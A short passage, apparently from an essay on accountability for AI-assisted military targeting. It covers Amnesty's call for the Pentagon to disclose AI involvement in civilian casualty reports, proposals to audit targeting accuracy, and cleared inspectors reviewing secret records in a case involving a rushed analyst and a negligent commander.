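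Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the commission that the Pentagon should state in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. This would be a modest start, because the law behind that report doesn't specifically require it. But a yes or no would not show whether the software caused an error, or whether staff would have made the same one without it. Feldstein goes further and wants the Pentagon to review operations afterwards and measure how often AI-assisted systems identified the intended target correctly.

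Militaries have reason to keep some of these records secret, since an enemy who knew what raised a score could avoid it. But an inspector or judge with a security clearance could read them without publishing them. In the repairman's case, they would find that the analyst had two minutes, and that the commander had the annex in his files for months but never opened it. They would then have good grounds for investigating the commander before the analyst.
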